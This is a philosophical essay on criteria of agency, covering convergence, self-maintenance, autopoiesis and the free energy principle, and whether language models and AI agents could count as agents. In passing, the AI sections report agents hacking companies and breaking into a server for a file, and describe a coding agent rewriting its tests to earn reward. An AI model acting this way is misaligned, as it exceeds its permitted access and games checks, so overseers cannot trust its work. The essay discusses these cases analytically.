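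The principle also needs a boundary, called a Markov blanket. This is a set of variables through which all influence between the inside and outside of the system must pass. Its sensory variables carry influence inward, and its active variables carry it outward. Free energy is never less than the surprisal and can be calculated from the states of the system and its blanket. Friston argued in 2013 that if a system has a blanket and has reached a steady state, its internal and active states will look as if they were minimizing free energy. The system will therefore appear to infer what is happening outside it and to act to preserve itself. Friston and several colleagues have taken this to be a mathematical version of autopoiesis.

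In effect, this is the same reduction with a probability distribution in place of a target set, and it has the same difficulty over which attractor to choose. Suppose the food supply in the small model fluctuates at random and nothing can restart the structure once it has gone. Sooner or later a shortage will last too long, so over an unlimited time death is by far the most probable state. Using only the probabilities for a living cell avoids this conclusion and is reasonable, but someone then has to separate the living states from the dead ones beforehand.

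Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer (2022) conclude that the free energy principle in its present form is in tension with autopoiesis and the enactive approach. Their most basic objection is that a system can persist without producing itself, as a crystal does. Once one of Friston's systems reaches its steady state, it doesn't have to regenerate any of its parts. Friston assumes that the system has a Markov blanket, and no process in the system produces it.

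They also deny that a Markov blanket is a version of operational closure. A blanket is a statistical condition that rules out direct influence between inside and outside, whereas the processes in a closed network only have to enable one another. Radiation can pass through a cell's membrane and damage its DNA, and the cell is still operationally closed as long as it survives. Finally, in a steady state the probability of each state no longer changes, which seems a poor description of anything that grows, learns or evolves.

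Supporters of the principle can answer the point about history with a version, described in *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022), that applies to paths through the state space and doesn't assume a steady state. For any given course of sensory states, the most likely course of internal and active states is one for which small variations hardly change the total free energy along the way. A caterpillar's path to becoming a butterfly could be the least surprising path even if the caterpillar never reaches a steady state. This answers the objection to steady states but leaves the harder problem of new variables, because the path still runs through a given space, divided in a given way into inside, blanket and outside.

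Critics also often object that the principle applies to far too much. Candle flames and pendulum clocks that swing in time with each other seem to satisfy it, and few people think that they infer anything. Nave argues that supporters of the principle must therefore either treat talk of goals and inference as only a convenient way of describing things or accept that pendulums literally have goals. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) respond by distinguishing several kinds of "particle", their word for a thing with a blanket, and suggest that one kind, which they call strange, may be apt for describing sentient behaviour. But the kinds depend on how a system's states divide up, so even strange particles need not make their own parts.

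*Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) accepts that the free energy principle is this broad. It compares it to the principle of least action in physics, which applies to every thrown ball but doesn't specify how to throw one. It treats the free energy principle as almost a tautology, a general description of "things" defined in a certain way, which no experiment could refute as mathematics. That is a fair defence against the charge that the principle is false, but it gives up the claim that matters here, because a description that fits a stone as well as a bacterium can't explain what the bacterium does that the stone doesn't. It may still be useful for building models of either.

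### The same systems, or the same explanation?

Even if the two criteria pick out the same systems, they might not explain the same thing about them, so the reduction could still fail as an explanation.

As they stand, the convergence and self-maintenance criteria do not pick out the same systems. The thermostat converges without producing itself, and the glider has a closed network of processes but is too fragile to meet the convergence criterion. One could narrow the convergence criterion to fit self-maintaining systems by requiring that the target include the system's own machinery and that this machinery do the restoring. The two criteria would then match because the second requirement adds production, which is the main idea of the self-maintenance criterion.

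Even a perfect match wouldn't make the explanations the same. If every animal with a heart also had kidneys, we still couldn't explain how blood circulates by describing kidneys. In the small model, knowing the basin lets us predict that a cell at 0.8 will grow to 2 without knowing anything about its chemistry. But to explain why there is a threshold at 0.5, or why the thermostat has none, we have to know that the structure is needed for its own production. Knowing that a cell makes its own enzymes, however, isn't enough to work out how many of them it can lose and still recover. We would have to measure its basin, or calculate it from the rates of the reactions.

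Another possibility is that self-maintenance explains convergence. In *From autopoiesis to self-optimization*, Froese, Weber and colleagues start from a system that is precarious and whose changes are partly irreversible. They report that it can reorganize itself so that it tends to satisfy many of its constraints together. They call the model very abstract, and it is far from a real cell. But if something similar happens in organisms, they would be good at reaching targets partly because they are precarious and have to keep remaking themselves. That could be an informative discovery only if self-maintenance and convergence are different.

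## Cases on which the two criteria disagree

A chess engine can win from many different positions, so it is an agent by the convergence criterion. It is not an agent by the self-maintenance criterion, because it has never made or repaired any part of itself. The table below applies both criteria to eight cases. For self-maintenance, it uses the definition from *Defining Agency*, which requires that a system maintain itself and that the behaviour in question contribute to this. An organism can therefore be an agent without being one in everything it does, as with the person who has a tremor.

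| Case | Behaviour | By convergence | By self-maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Winning a game | Agent | Not an agent |
| Guided missile | Chasing an aircraft | Agent | Not an agent |
| Virus | Getting a cell to copy it | Borderline | Not an agent |
| Dormant spore | Lasting until conditions improve | Not an agent while dormant | Not an agent while dormant |
| Spawning salmon | Swimming upriver to breed | Agent | Agent in general, but not in this |
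| Stinging honeybee | Defending the hive | Agent | Agent in general, but not in this |
| Hunger striker | Refusing food to win a demand | Agent | Agent in general, but not in this |
| Company | Staying in business | Agent | Disputed |

A game-playing engine treats each of its opponent's moves as a disturbance to overcome, and a heat-seeking missile turns when its target aircraft turns. Neither depends on its own activity for its parts, and the missile destroys itself when it reaches its target.

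A virus particle has no metabolism and drifts until it meets a suitable cell. The infection that follows converges in a sense, since the cell can end up full of copies whether one particle or a thousand entered it. But a particle outside a cell hardly steers toward anything, so the virus is a borderline case. It doesn't maintain itself either, because the cell's ribosomes and enzymes make the virus's parts. In Maturana and Varela's terms, infection makes an autopoietic cell more like an allopoietic machine, a factory for viruses.

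The spore is the only case in the table on which the criteria agree. It stays as it is, like the water in Flint's bottle, and does almost nothing to maintain itself. Both verdicts change if we consider the bacterium's whole life, since the spore germinates when nutrients return. Stapleton and Froese (2015), in *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?*, suggest that an agent need not meet the conditions for agency all the time. Their example is a lizard that plays dead until a cat loses interest. But the lizard is back to normal within minutes, whereas a spore may lie dormant for years, and Stapleton and Froese leave open how long a period we should consider.

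The salmon, the bee and the hunger striker are harder cases for the self-maintenance criterion. A Pacific salmon finds its way back to the river where it hatched, gets past rapids, stops eating, breeds and dies. When a worker honeybee stings a mammal, her barbed sting usually stays in the skin and tears out part of her abdomen. A hunger striker refuses food despite hunger and pressure from the authorities. All three pursue their targets robustly and have maintained themselves until then, but this behavior shortens their lives.

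### Acts against one's own survival

Ayn Rand defended an extreme version of the view that these cases challenge. In *The Objectivist Ethics* (1964), she argues that every organism's ultimate value is its own life, and that plants and animals, unlike humans, cannot act for their own destruction because they do not choose their values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ayn Rand* reports the objection that animals of many species risk death to reproduce, or to protect their young or their group. Huemer, in *Critique of "The Objectivist Ethics"*, adds that natural selection favours whatever makes more copies of an organism's genes, so if living things had a single ultimate value, it would be copying their genes rather than surviving.

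Theorists of biological autonomy don't claim that animals always act to survive, and they can allow for mistakes by requiring only that the mechanism behind an action usually help to maintain the organism. But allowing for mistakes doesn't cover the salmon, because its journey upriver is fatal even when everything goes well. If survival were the standard, a salmon that got lost and lived another year at sea would have done better than one that bred.

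The objection to the self-maintenance criterion requires only that the agent have a goal for which it will give up staying alive. A political demand can be such a goal, even if the hunger striker doesn't aim at death. O'Keeffe, in *Suicide and Self-Starvation*, discusses the death of the IRA prisoner Bobby Sands and proposes that only a person who intends death, and not as a means to something else, commits suicide. This may be a good account of suicide, but the objection doesn't depend on whether the hunger striker commits suicide.

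### Is something else maintaining itself?

*Defining Agency* allows for self-maintaining patterns other than metabolism, such as habits. A hunger striker might therefore be maintaining a social identity at the expense of the body. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, points out that voting and writing a book are also hard to explain by the body's needs. She thinks it is more accurate to attribute such actions to the person, a higher-level system of mental processes with its own goals.

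The British suffragette Marion Wallace-Dunlop went on hunger strike in prison in 1909. Machin argues in *Performances of Death* that the strike helped create a political identity, that of the disciplined "true suffragette". This fits the idea that people can act for the sake of an identity, but if the strike created this identity, Wallace-Dunlop can't have gone on strike to maintain it. She may have been maintaining an older one, as a campaigner for the vote.

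The reply also makes the criterion very easy to satisfy, because almost any behaviour fits some identity. Suppose a woman who has never done anything heroic runs into a burning building to save a stranger. We could say she was maintaining her identity as a brave person, but our only evidence for that identity would be the act we were trying to explain. To avoid this, a defender would have to show that the identity was a closed and precarious network before she acted, and nobody has a good method for doing so. The reply also does not cover the salmon, which makes its journey upriver only once and has no habit to keep up.

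Another reply is that the self-maintaining system is larger than the body. For the salmon it would include the offspring, though, as we saw, this makes it doubtful whether the fish succeeds for itself. For the bee it would be the colony. Stapleton and Froese compare colonies with flocks of birds. A simulated flock needs only three rules: each bird avoids collisions, matches its neighbours' velocity and stays near the centre. The flock exists exactly when the birds follow all three, so it has no way to adjust itself when it is in danger. Stapleton and Froese therefore doubt that it has norms of its own.

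An insect colony adjusts itself to keep its temperature and food supply within limits it can survive, since both depend on what the insects do and influence what they do next. The colony also produces new members, uses chemical markers to tell them from strangers, and has guards at its entrances. Stapleton and Froese conclude that it arguably qualifies as an agent. If so, a bee that dies defending the colony would be helping to maintain the system she belongs to, much as some white blood cells do.

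A drawback is that the bee may lose her own agency. Our bodies make some of their cells kill themselves, and Stapleton and Froese ask whether a body "confiscates" its cells' agency in this way. They think a part and a whole can both be agents, to different degrees and at different levels of description. But if stinging counts as an action because it maintains the colony, then gathering nectar presumably does too, since most of the nectar goes to the hive. Nearly everything a worker does would then be the colony's action, and it would be hard to find much that she does for herself.

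It is also unclear where to stop enlarging the system. Tomczyk reports that the cognitive scientist Fred Cummins treats the kitten and its mother from *Defining Agency* as one system, so that the kitten's movement comes from inside the system. If an observer may redraw the boundary like this, self-maintenance depends on the observer almost as much as a target configuration set does. The problem is worse for people, because they belong to several groups at once. Wallace-Dunlop was a member of the suffragette movement and a subject of the state, and her strike helped to maintain the movement but disrupted the prison and the state.

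### Survival as a condition for having goals

A more promising reply is that self-maintenance explains why an organism can have goals at all, but not what each goal is. A human body maintains a brain, and the brain can form the goal of winning the vote whether or not winning is good for the body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about desire. Sexual desire comes from our capacity to reproduce, but it doesn't follow that people should satisfy it only when they want children.

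The philosopher Robert Nozick used related reasoning against Rand in 1971. *Criticism of Nozick on Objectivism* (Forrester, 2015) sets out the steps in a hostile summary. Even if only living things can have values, it doesn't follow that life is a value. If nobody ever got cancer, we wouldn't value a cure for it, but this doesn't make cancer valuable. One could answer that life is necessary for *all* values, whereas cancer is necessary only for some. But on Rand's view, being destructible is also necessary for all values, and we don't conclude that being destructible is good.

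This reply handles the hunger striker well, and probably the bee and the salmon too. But accepting it means giving up the claim that an organism's norms come from what it needs to exist. If a fast succeeds when it wins a concession, the standard of success comes from what the striker wants. Only self-maintaining systems can then have goals of their own, but those goals can be anything, which makes it less obvious why self-maintenance should be required at all.

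Rand's most famous argument is a thought experiment about an immortal robot that moves and acts but that nothing can affect in any way. Rand concludes that it would have nothing to gain or lose, and so no values, interests or goals. Nozick asked why someone couldn't program such a machine to value states of affairs that don't affect it. Critics also object that Rand begs the question by assuming that nothing can harm a non-living thing. Forrester thinks Rand is right in substance but dislikes the example because the robot would break the laws of physics. But a physically impossible example can still test a claim about what it takes to have a goal.

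Rand describes a robot that can't be changed or damaged, but these are separate properties. If nothing about the robot can change, it can't register where a vase is or notice that someone has moved it. It would then fail the convergence criterion too, for reasons unrelated to survival. If its memory can change but nothing can damage it, it could carry the vase to the table as reliably as an ordinary robot. IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, published a reply to Rand with a similar argument, that an indestructible robot with human abilities would still have values and motivation.

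A defender of Rand can ask how we would tell this robot's goals from its side effects. If it gathers stones into piles, it also leaves footprints, so why are the piles its goal and not the footprints? By the convergence criterion, the piles are its goal because it rebuilds them if we scatter them, but doesn't replace the footprints if we sweep them away. This test makes no reference to survival.

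The test doesn't show that failure would matter to the robot. But something can matter to a being whose own existence is never at risk. Imagine a woman whom nothing can kill or injure, and who has a mortal child. She could want the child to be safe and be devastated if it died. It would be strange to say that this goal wasn't her own just because her survival didn't depend on it. Jonas and the enactive theorists may be right that we have something at stake because we are living things, but her case suggests that what is at stake need not be our own survival.

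Being destructible isn't enough for having goals either. Huemer points out that a cloud has to absorb more water to keep existing, but autonomy theorists can exclude it because it lacks closure of constraints. They have no equally good reply to the case of the invulnerable mother, except that she is too unlike any real agent to be a fair test.

### Groups and people with machines

*Defining Agency* allows for agents that aren't alive, and Tomczyk argues that some exist. She first applies the paper's three conditions to a person solving a problem with a phone or computer. According to the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, the person and the device form a single cognitive system if each continuously affects the other. That system sets its own boundary, starts its own activity and pursues something of value to it. The person is responsible for all of this, but Tomczyk holds that it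 doesn't matter which part of the system is responsible.

She makes a similar case for groups. Members of a group develop norms by talking to one another, and these norms shape what the members do. The systems theorist John Mingers objects that a group doesn't produce its members, who can leave it or belong to several groups at once. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann had tried to avoid this problem by treating communications, not people, as the components of a social system. Each communication leads to others, so the system produces its own components. Mingers replies that Luhmann doesn't explain how communications arise from the people who make them.

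Tomczyk acknowledges that groups and human–machine systems meet the conditions only through their living members, which seems to weaken the argument considerably. If a system can qualify because one of its parts does, then a missile together with the pilot who steers it remotely might be an agent, but that would tell us little about the missile itself. The argument does support the narrower claim that an agent need not be alive *as a whole*. It doesn't show that something with no living parts could be an agent, though Tomczyk expects that an artificial agent may be possible.

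A company meets one of the autonomy theorists' requirements, adaptivity, in nearly Di Paolo's sense. Insolvency is its viability boundary, its accounts show whether it is drifting that way, and its managers can cut costs before it gets there. It is less clear whether a company produces itself. If its components are its employees, it doesn't, but if they are decisions and contracts, it may. The table therefore lists the company as disputed.

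Accepting groups as agents could also have practical consequences. Stapleton and Froese think that institutions such as countries, which outlast their members, might meet the criteria to some extent. But they cite Di Paolo's warning against taking the ideal of living in a superorganism too far, since people have less freedom the more their society resembles a single agent.

### What is the word "agent" for?

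One reason to ask whether something is an agent is to predict how it will affect the rest of the world. *Decomposing agency capabilities without desires*, an essay on AI risk, observes that agents' choices shape the world significantly, and that we often call something an agent when this makes it easier to predict. Convergence may be enough for this purpose. A pilot needs to know that the missile will follow the aircraft through a turn, and whether it maintains itself makes no difference. Self-maintenance matters more over longer periods, because people can stop a machine that depends on them by no longer repairing or refuelling it.

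We might instead want to know whose interests count. Convergence is a poor guide here, since nobody thinks jamming a missile's guidance wrongs the missile. Self-maintenance at least gives a sense in which things can go well or badly for a system. But a bacterium maintains itself too, and few people think washing their hands wrongs bacteria. Most philosophers base moral status on sentience, the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experiences, which neither criterion requires.

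Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, proposes describing agency in five dimensions instead of looking for a single dividing line:

- Goal-directedness is the tendency to seek out certain states in many situations and keep to them despite disturbances. All living things have at least a little of it, and so does a chess engine.
- Autonomy is the ability to start behaving without someone's prompting, and at higher levels to rely on learning rather than built-in knowledge. (Biological autonomy is a different property.)
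- Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without someone else's help.
- Planning is the ability to make decisions that depend on one another over time. A minimal form requires having learned that one outcome can be useful for reaching another, as scrub jays apparently have.
- Intentionality is the ability to act for reasons, which for Dung involves having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons.

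On this account, one system has more agency than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. A chess engine that learned by playing against itself probably plans better than a salmon, but the salmon has more efficacy because it can swim up a real river, so neither has more agency overall.

The dimensions also bear differently on the two practical questions. Dung suggests that an AI system's tendency to seek power depends on goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy and planning, while the relevance of intentionality is unclear. Dung also raises three claims about moral status without committing to any of them. Goal-directedness is necessary but not sufficient for a system to have interests based on its agency. Planning may give a system an interest in not being killed, because death would frustrate its long-term goals. A system that reflects on its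 interests and endorses them may have interests that matter morally. These claims show how a system could score high on every dimension relevant to danger and still have no moral claim on us.

Dung's five dimensions don't include self-maintenance. Dung wants an account that applies to systems of any origin and material, and defines goal-directedness in a way close to the convergence criterion. We could add a sixth dimension for how far a system produces and maintains itself, which would separate the salmon from the missile. But this probably wouldn't satisfy a self-maintenance theorist, who would say that a system that doesn't maintain itself is not an agent at all, just as Dung says of a system with no goal-directedness.

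Some writers on AI go further and deny that agency is a natural kind, a category that reflects divisions in the world and not just our interests. Gold is a natural kind, whereas "weed" just means a plant that gardeners don't want. If agency is more like "weed", then once we know how a system makes decisions, what it depends on and what it can repair, there is no further fact about whether it is really an agent. The different ways people use the word fit this view. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) uses "agency" for a kind of process and "agent" for a system with a certain internal architecture. *A Phylogeny of Agents* notes that an ant colony, which finds a new route when something blocks its path, is an agent under most definitions. But an economist might describe the colony as a market, and researchers in other fields would describe it differently.

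One argument against pluralism is that the relevant properties usually occur together in animals. A dog pursues targets, starts its own behaviour, maintains itself and has something to lose, so people rarely had to ask which of these made it an agent. This clustering might be a sign of a natural kind, or an accident of which systems existed before people built chess engines and missiles. A pluralist can accept that whether a goal is a system's own is a real question, and that self-maintenance may help to answer it, but denies that we can infer from the answer how well the system will reach its targets or whether we owe it anything.

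## Can artificial systems meet the self-maintenance criterion?

The chess engine and the guided missile fail the self-maintenance criterion because they don't make their own parts. Perhaps engineers have simply never built a machine that does. Perhaps the trouble is that these machines run on programs, and no program could do what a cell does. Or perhaps nothing that people make could meet the criterion, whatever its materials. These explanations correspond to three claims:

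- Present AI systems fail the criterion.
- Any program must fail it.
- No artefact could meet it.

The claim that no artefact can meet the criterion is the strongest, and would rule out even a cell that chemists had assembled from ordinary molecules. Evidence that present AI fails the criterion does little to support either of the stronger claims, though writers on AI and life often move from one claim to another without saying so.

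### Two kinds of autonomy

Engineers and theorists of biology use the word "autonomous" differently, which causes some of the confusion. *Autonomy* (Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo, 2007) distinguishes behavioural from constitutive autonomy. A system has behavioural autonomy if it can interact with its surroundings in a stable or flexible way, even if a designer decided what it is and what it is for. It has constitutive autonomy only if it produces its own identity, as a cell does. Some engineers call a robot autonomous if it carries its own batteries and computer, and at least one writer extends the word to remotely controlled Mars rovers. Other engineers require the robot to complete its tasks reliably and robustly, which is close to the convergence criterion.

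Froese and colleagues argue that behavioural autonomy applies to so many systems that the term risks becoming meaningless, while constitutive autonomy is more precise but applies to hardly anything except organisms. They suggest treating the two as separate dimensions. In 2007 they thought that artificial systems had gained behavioural autonomy since the 1990s, but that few researchers were even working on the constitutive kind.

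Behavioural autonomy has since grown greatly. *Do AI agents have minds?* (Information Age, 2026), by the philosopher Tom Cochrane, describes AI agents that work in communicating swarms and have hacked technology companies and solved famous open problems in mathematics. None of this bears on constitutive autonomy, since an agent could do all of it on hardware that people built and maintain.

### Language models, condition by condition

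A language model is a program that repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, using billions of numbers, called weights, that were fixed during training. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) test such models against the three conditions from *Defining Agency*, which Barandiaran co-wrote. They conclude that language models fail two of the conditions completely and the third in part. They accept that a language model could easily count as an agent if having a mind only meant drawing inferences from representations of the world, but they reject that theory.

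Most of their argument concerns a plain chatbot. They also discuss the additions that turn a chatbot into what companies call an agent: memory, planning, checking its own work, tools, and cooperation with other models. These additions had modest results when they wrote, and agents now work on long tasks with much less supervision. The verdicts change as follows:

| Condition | Plain language model | Agent with memory, tools and long tasks |
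|---|---|---|
| Individuality | Fails. People build and maintain it, and running it leaves no trace in it. | Its notes shape what it does later, but it does not make its weights or hardware. |
| Normativity | Fails. Its makers set its training objective, and it is not at risk. | It corrects many of its errors, but by the standards of its task. |
| Interactional asymmetry | Fails in part, because it only responds to prompts. | Mostly passes. It decides what to look at and what to do next. |

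The claim that language models fail the asymmetry condition was always the least convincing. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a model as rolling downhill from its prompt, though they add that it can partly rewrite the landscape as it rolls, because each word it produces becomes part of its next input. An agent with tools can do much more, such as connect to a new source of data or arrange for a program to wake it when a file changes. In the terms of *Defining Agency*, its internal state then changes the conditions under which it interacts with its environment. A person usually gives the agent its task, but people often act at someone else's request too, and we still count that as action.

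The individual is harder to identify in a language model. According to Barandiaran and Almendros, the candidates include the text passing through the model, the fixed operations that transform it, and the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is computing. They compare a language model to Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. Leonard is clearly an agent, which suggests that relying on external notes doesn't rule out agency. But his body maintains itself whether or not he keeps notes, so his individuality doesn't have to come from them.

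An AI agent's notes might bring it closer to meeting the criterion. Suppose an agent spends three days writing software. It can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so every few hours it summarizes its progress and loses the rest. Its plan survives only if each summary repeats it. The plan also leads the agent to write summaries that contain the plan, so it helps to sustain itself. That is a little like a habit, and *Defining Agency* allows habits to count as self-maintaining.

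The resemblance doesn't go very far. In a closed set of constraints, each must depend on another, so a plan that renews only itself is not closed. We could divide the notes into a plan and a record of completed steps, each of which affects how the agent rewrites the other, and these might form a closed set, as two stretches of a river might. But the agent does not act to keep the pattern going. The plan is meant to end when the software is finished, and the programmers would treat it as a bug if the plan led the agent to keep copying it forever.

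On norms, Barandiaran and Almendros cite ChatGPT's failure to notice its mistakes unless someone asks about them. This is now weak evidence, because an agent can run its code, read the error message and try again, although a guided missile also corrects its errors. Their point that nothing is at risk for the model holds up better. If the agent's code fails, its weights are undamaged, and someone could store the agent for a year and restart it exactly where it stopped. An agent that had to earn money for its computing time would depend on its own success to keep running, but so does the control centre of Britain's electricity grid, whose parts would survive a blackout.

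The claim about present AI therefore seems correct, although some of the original reasons for it do not hold. The decisive reasons are that AI agents do not produce or repair the things that make them work, and that their activity is not generally directed at doing so.

### Whose goal is a misaligned goal?

Cochrane argues in Information Age that AI agents develop unexpected sub-goals only on the way to an aim that people have set, just as a footballer's run past a defender is pointless apart from the aim of scoring. One could object that AI agents sometimes pursue goals no one gave them, so these goals must be their own. Cochrane's argument answers this for an agent that breaks into a server because it needs a file for its task, but not obviously for an agent whose overall aim differs from the one its makers intended.

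Shea addresses that case in a paper published in *Mind & Language* in November 2026. Shea accepts that AI agents, unlike rocks and glaciers, have purposes, but holds that these purposes come from outside, even when an agent's goals are not the ones people wanted it to have. For example, developers might reward a coding agent whenever its software passes a set of tests, and the agent might learn to rewrite the tests. Nobody wanted this, but the goal is still not the agent's own, because it comes from a training process that other people set up, and rewriting the tests does nothing to maintain the agent.

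If training makes an AI agent's purposes external, natural selection should do the same for a bacterium's, since it also shaped the bacterium from outside. A self-maintenance theorist can answer that the sugar a bacterium reaches today provides energy to maintain the machinery that found it. A finished AI agent has no similar loop. Training comes closer to one, since rewarded behaviour changes the weights to make that behaviour more likely. An agent that kept learning after its release, from events that affected its own ability to continue, would be harder to distinguish from the bacterium.

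Shea thinks AI systems could develop purposes of their own, since such purposes don't have to be biological, and sees "tiny hints" of this already. But Shea regards this as only one of several paths open to developers, who could instead keep making more powerful tools whose purposes all come from living things.

An AI system with its own purposes would also need some consistency among them. Shea argues in *Representation and Agency* that an agent needs mechanisms to keep one of its actions from undermining what it is trying to achieve with another. A person at a buffet, for example, weighs hunger against what friends will think. This requirement makes it harder to identify the agent in an AI system. The same model may help one customer write an advertisement and another get it banned, so if the model is the agent, its actions often undermine each other. A single run of the model is more consistent,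 but it usually lasts only as long as the task.

### Jaeger's three differences

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) makes the stronger claim that no purely algorithmic system can be a true agent, even in a robot's body. Jaeger defines an algorithm as any sequence of precisely defined logical or mathematical operations, even if it never ends or includes random choices. Jaeger bases the claim on three differences between organisms and algorithms.

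An agent must set its own goals. An organism can do this because it produces itself, which gives it the basic goal of staying alive. Someone else provides an algorithm's instructions, data, objective and computing environment, so it cannot set its own goals.

The premise about algorithms fairly describes how people use them, but it is not obviously true of every possible program. Jaeger grants that computers can run self-producing processes, and mentions programs that rewrite their own rules. The complaint about present AI is that it has the wrong kind of complexity. A neural network may need an enormous number of steps, none of which can be skipped, but its basic instructions stay the same throughout, whereas an organism keeps building the constraints that direct its own processes. If this difference is the problem, it is a problem with current designs, so it supports the claim about present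 AI but not the claim about all programs.

**Embodiment.** Engineers separate software from hardware so that one computer can run many programs. Jaeger contrasts this with the cell. A cell's DNA is loosely like a tape of symbols, and its enzymes are like the machine that reads the tape. But the cell makes this machine by reading the tape, and the resulting proteins fold into their working shapes only in the right chemical conditions, which the DNA doesn't specify. A program would have to generate its own hardware to be embodied in this way.

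This difference is real and comes closest to the self-maintenance criterion, but the separation of software from hardware is less peculiar to computers than Jaeger suggests. Ribosomes will read almost any suitable gene, which is why a virus can take over a cell and drug companies can get bacteria to produce human insulin. A cell therefore also has general-purpose machinery that can run instructions from outside. The criterion requires a system to make its parts, and a system could do that even if its instructions also worked elsewhere. Jaeger names three things that a program would need in order to make its own hardware: an architecture that allows intrinsic goals, a kind of computing without the usual separation, and much more flexible materials. All three are lacking at present, but these are engineering obstacles and don't prove that such a program is impossible.

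**Large and small worlds.** An algorithm operates in a small world, where every possible problem is already well defined. An organism lives in a large world, where information is scarce and often misleading, and it must first work out what is relevant. Jaeger argues that no algorithm can do this in general, because it would need a defined set of possibilities to search, and defining that set would already require knowing what is relevant.

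Yet Jaeger says that even a bacterium solves this problem, using evolved mechanisms that tell nutrients from toxins. If a fixed mechanism is enough for the bacterium, an equivalent one should be enough for a program. The regress applies only to a system that must justify every judgement of relevance by a further search, and neither the bacterium nor the program has to do that. Jaeger also wrote that the field had made very little progress on common sense and ambiguity, whereas Barandiaran and Almendros report that language models had already passed common-sense tests designed to be especially hard for them. In any case, coping with a messy world is a form of intelligence, and a robot could be very good at it without ever repairing itself.

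Jaeger expects that general artificial intelligence, if anyone creates it, will come from a biological laboratory. The argument therefore applies to programs and does not rule out other artefacts.

### Rosen's argument that no program could model an organism

Jaeger's argument builds on a more technical one from Rosen, who concluded that no program could completely model a system that is closed to efficient causation.

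One way to write Rosen's closure uses three equations. Let *a* stand for food, *f* for metabolism, *b* for what metabolism makes and φ for repair:

*f*(*a*) = *b*

φ(*b*) = *f*

*b*(*f*) = φ

The last equation closes the circle because the products act on metabolism to produce repair. Every function is then the output of another, so none can come before the rest. Rosen argued, roughly, that a program can't contain such a circle because it has to build complicated functions from simpler ones that are already given.

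In 2009 Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart replied that computer scientists routinely handle such circles. They expressed the closure in the lambda calculus, a notation for computation in which functions can take other functions, or themselves, as inputs. A crude example shows that the equations are computable. Let *X* be a function that returns itself whatever its input, which a programmer can write in two lines. If *f*, φ and *b* are all *X*, then *f*(*a*) is *X*, φ(*b*) is *X* and *b*(*f*) is *X*, so all three equations hold.

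*X* is clearly not an organism, and a defender of Rosen could object that it treats products, metabolism and repair as the same thing. But if each has a finite number of possibilities, a program could keep them separate and store a table of what makes what. Circularity alone therefore doesn't prevent a system from being computed. Dominique Chu and Weng Kin Ho had already concluded in 2006 that Rosen's central proof was wrong, partly because some of its main notions were badly defined.

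Mossio, Longo and Stewart left open whether closure captures everything important about life, and suggested that a fuller definition might create real obstacles to computation. Jaeger accepts that programs can capture closure but agrees with Rosen that any simulation of an organism must be incomplete. The best reason for this may be that organisms acquire new variables, which a modeller could hardly list beforehand. *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* (Soto and Sonnenschein, 2025) gives the example of the swim bladder, a gas-filled organ that helps a fish float and also became a new place for bacteria to live.

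Even if Rosen was right, his conclusion is about *models* of organisms. A program may fail to predict everything a cell will do, but it doesn't follow that a machine couldn't maintain itself.

### Simulating self-production and carrying it out

A simulation can be accurate without doing what it simulates. A program could model the simplified bacterium's loop of enzyme, membrane and ribosomes by storing the amount of each as a number. If we set the amount of membrane to zero and stop the enzyme from making more, the simulated ribosomes stop forming and the whole simulated cell decays, but the computer is unaffected and keeps running. Even while the simulated enzyme was working, it didn't repair any part of the computer.

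*On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025) makes the same point about the free energy principle. It holds that a programmer can use the principle's formulas to run a simulated agent but that, unlike in a living thing, the natural variability of the agent's own internal states does not drive what happens. On this view, the physics of the hardware matters as well as the form of the equations.

Whether a simulation can be autopoietic depends on what we count as its parts. The glider in the Game of Life has a closed network of processes on its grid, regardless of who supplies the electricity. A theorist could say that the glider produces itself on the grid, just as a cell does in physical space. Froese and colleagues report that several researchers reject this in principle, including Rosen, Evan Thompson and, by 1997, Varela, who had helped build the first computer model of autopoiesis.

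Much of this dispute is about how to apply the word. If self-production on a grid is enough, a program can meet at least part of the criterion, but this would not show that it can keep itself running without human upkeep. Someone who wants to know whether a machine depends on us needs to use the word in its physical sense.

A program on its own fails the physical version of the criterion, because a list of instructions can't make anything without a machine to carry them out. But DNA on its own fails too, and organisms that contain DNA can still maintain themselves. Suppose a program controlled a factory whose robots built and repaired one another, the power supply and the computers that ran the program. The program would direct the production of the computers, and the computers would keep the program in working order. The factory as a whole would maintain itself, with the program as one of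 its parts.

So the claim that any program must fail the criterion is true of abstract programs, but it doesn't rule out a physical system that a program controls. Ruling that out would require showing that a factory like this is impossible, which neither Jaeger's regress nor Rosen's circle does.

### Could any artefact qualify?

Maturana and Varela would have rejected the claim about artefacts, since they called living systems machines and their definition of living systems specifies no materials. Froese and colleagues quote Varela's remark that if the definition is right, living systems "could be made at will". Varela thought that whether anyone *should* make one was an ethical question.

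People who disagree usually point to where an artefact's purpose comes from. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, traces the long history of contrasting artefacts, which get their purposes from outside, with organisms, which seem to have purposes intrinsically. *Machine Intentions* describes the corresponding doubt about whether a robot could ever act of its own accord if its design completely determines what it is for.

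Doubting that a machine can have its own goals because someone designed it confuses how the machine began with how it works now. Farmers have bred wheat for thousands of years to serve their own purposes, but each plant still builds its own roots and leaves and repairs damage to them. If this gives the plant a goal of its own, the farmer's purpose doesn't cancel it. The same would be true of a cell that chemists had designed from scratch, so having a designer doesn't by itself disqualify a machine.

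Soto and Sonnenschein instead base their argument on the materials and history of organisms. They claim that an organism's functions are inseparable from its particular proteins, membranes and DNA, while a hammer can be made from many materials as long as they are hard enough. From this they infer that agency is inseparable from an organism's materials too. Organisms also come from earlier organisms, whereas a flame can start without an earlier flame. They add that an AI system couldn't produce its own hardware, and that any agency it seemed to have would belong to its makers.

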